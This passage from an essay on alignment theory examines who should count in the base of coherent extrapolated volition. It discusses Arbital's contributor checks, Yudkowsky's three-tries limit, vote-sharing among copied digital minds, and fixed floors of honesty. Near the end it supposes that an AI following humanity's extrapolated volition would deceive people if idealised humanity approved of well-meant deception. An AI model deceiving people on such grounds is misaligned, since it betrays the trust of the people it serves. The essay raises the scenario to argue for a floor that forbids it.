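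The repair also uses vague terms. A fanatic who believes that punishment saves Steve's soul might call it concern for his well-being. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the terms avoids the disaster, which seems right for torture. The terms are harder to apply to ordinary conflicts. If a town wants a road where Steve's house stands, it is unclear whether that wish is about Steve. He could veto the road if the terms are read broadly, but would have no special say if they are read narrowly. Cederborg presents the repair as a large family of possible designs, so its effect on any particular decision is still open.

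### Removing people who care for nobody

Arbital considers a different danger, which it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Perhaps 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily let people create artificial persons and mistreat them. The 10% who object might include the people building the AI. Arbital suggests a series of checks:

1. Extrapolate everyone's volition and see what it would do.
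2. Extrapolate the volitions of the project's contributors alone, weighted by contribution, and let them accept or reject that result. They may not amend it.
3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out every part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. Let the contributors accept or reject this fallback too. If they reject it, shut the AI down.

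The programmers would also have to remove the extrapolated people's worry about being checked, so that nobody adjusts their wishes to pass. Arbital defends the fallback as a kind of poetic justice, because people who think it acceptable to act without regard for others can't easily complain when others leave them out.

It nevertheless draws a second vague boundary, between people who care about others and people who don't. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 10 would care about everyone if they had unchecked power, 50 would care about nobody, and 40 would look after their relatives and compatriots but ignore everyone else. If the 40 count as caring about others, they outnumber the 10 by four to one. If they don't, the 10 decide alone. The disputed members of the original base might amount to 1% of humanity, but in this example they amount to 40%. Excluding parts of people instead of whole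 people would make the boundary finer, but it would still be vague.

It is also unclear exactly who counts as a contributor. Arbital suggests weighting people by what they did, by what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or by how much of their potential they gave. The first measure might give a rich donor more weight than a poor volunteer, and the last might do the reverse. Since the contributors can only say yes or no, a small change in their weights could replace the volition of all humanity with that of a selected part of it.

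In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a blunter limit on such choices. If the first attempt produced something dreadful, the programmers could try again with a different basis, such as an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people, but they should have about three tries in all. Searching sixteen possible bases for one they liked would be gerrymandering, as it would be for a chair to pick an electorate after seeing the votes.

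### Copied minds and altered people

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that software is quick and easy to copy, so digital minds could soon vastly outnumber humans. Under ordinary democratic principles, they would then control the government. Suppose 8 billion people split 52% to 48% on a question, a margin of 320 million. One digital mind on the losing side could reverse the result by making 320,000,001 copies of itself, if each copy had a vote.

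It is unclear whether each copy is a new person. An exact copy might instead be another instance of the same person, much as a second printing is not a new novel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever makes copies might have to share their own voting power with them. A mind and its million copies would then have one vote in total, whether or not the copies are new people.

Vote-sharing works best while the copies remain alike. Two copies that have lived apart for fifty years may disagree about most things, and giving each only half a vote then looks unfair. Giving each a full vote once they differ enough would restore the incentive to make copies, and someone would have to decide how much difference is enough. Vote-sharing also doesn't cover newly designed minds that aren't copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they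 must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies, even if those copies matter morally as much as anyone else.

Limiting the base to those who exist on a certain date would remove the reward for making copies after that date. But if people knew the date in advance, they would have a strong reason to make copies before it.

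A single digital mind could also have superhumanly strong preferences, so that it outweighed millions of people under any method that weighs preferences by strength. Some methods prevent this by rescaling everyone's preferences to give each individual an equal say. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. Limiting each member's weight makes strong preferences less dangerous, but it makes the outcome depend more on who counts as a member, because everyone admitted gets a full say.

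Enhanced humans would probably be fewer but more distinctive. If 10 million people had greatly altered their minds, they would make up about 0.1% of humanity. With equal votes, they could reverse only a margin smaller than 10 million. If the strength and clarity of their wishes gave each ten times the usual weight, they could reverse a margin of almost 100 million. It would be awkward to exclude them for no longer being human, since the extrapolation would model everyone as knowing more and thinking faster, and might change an ordinary person more than enhancement had changed the enhanced people.

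### Limits that no volition can override

Recent writers have tended to expect less from extrapolation. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It considers many actors pursuing different goals. Without a single decision for all humanity, there is no single result that borderline members could reverse. But when the actors' goals conflict, they still need a way to resolve the conflict, and a vote or a bargain would again raise the question of who takes part.

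*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down". Under that proposal, the only test of a right answer is what humanity would want, so nothing is settled until the whole problem of extrapolation is solved. The paper instead proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and respect for predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. If idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception, an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated volition would deceive people, but an AI with the fixed floor would not.

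Changing who belongs to the base can't change what the floor forbids. But like the library's charter, the floor is stable because people wrote it before anyone consulted the members. In 2004, Yudkowsky refused to write such a floor, although he guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would adopt its own bill of rights. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.
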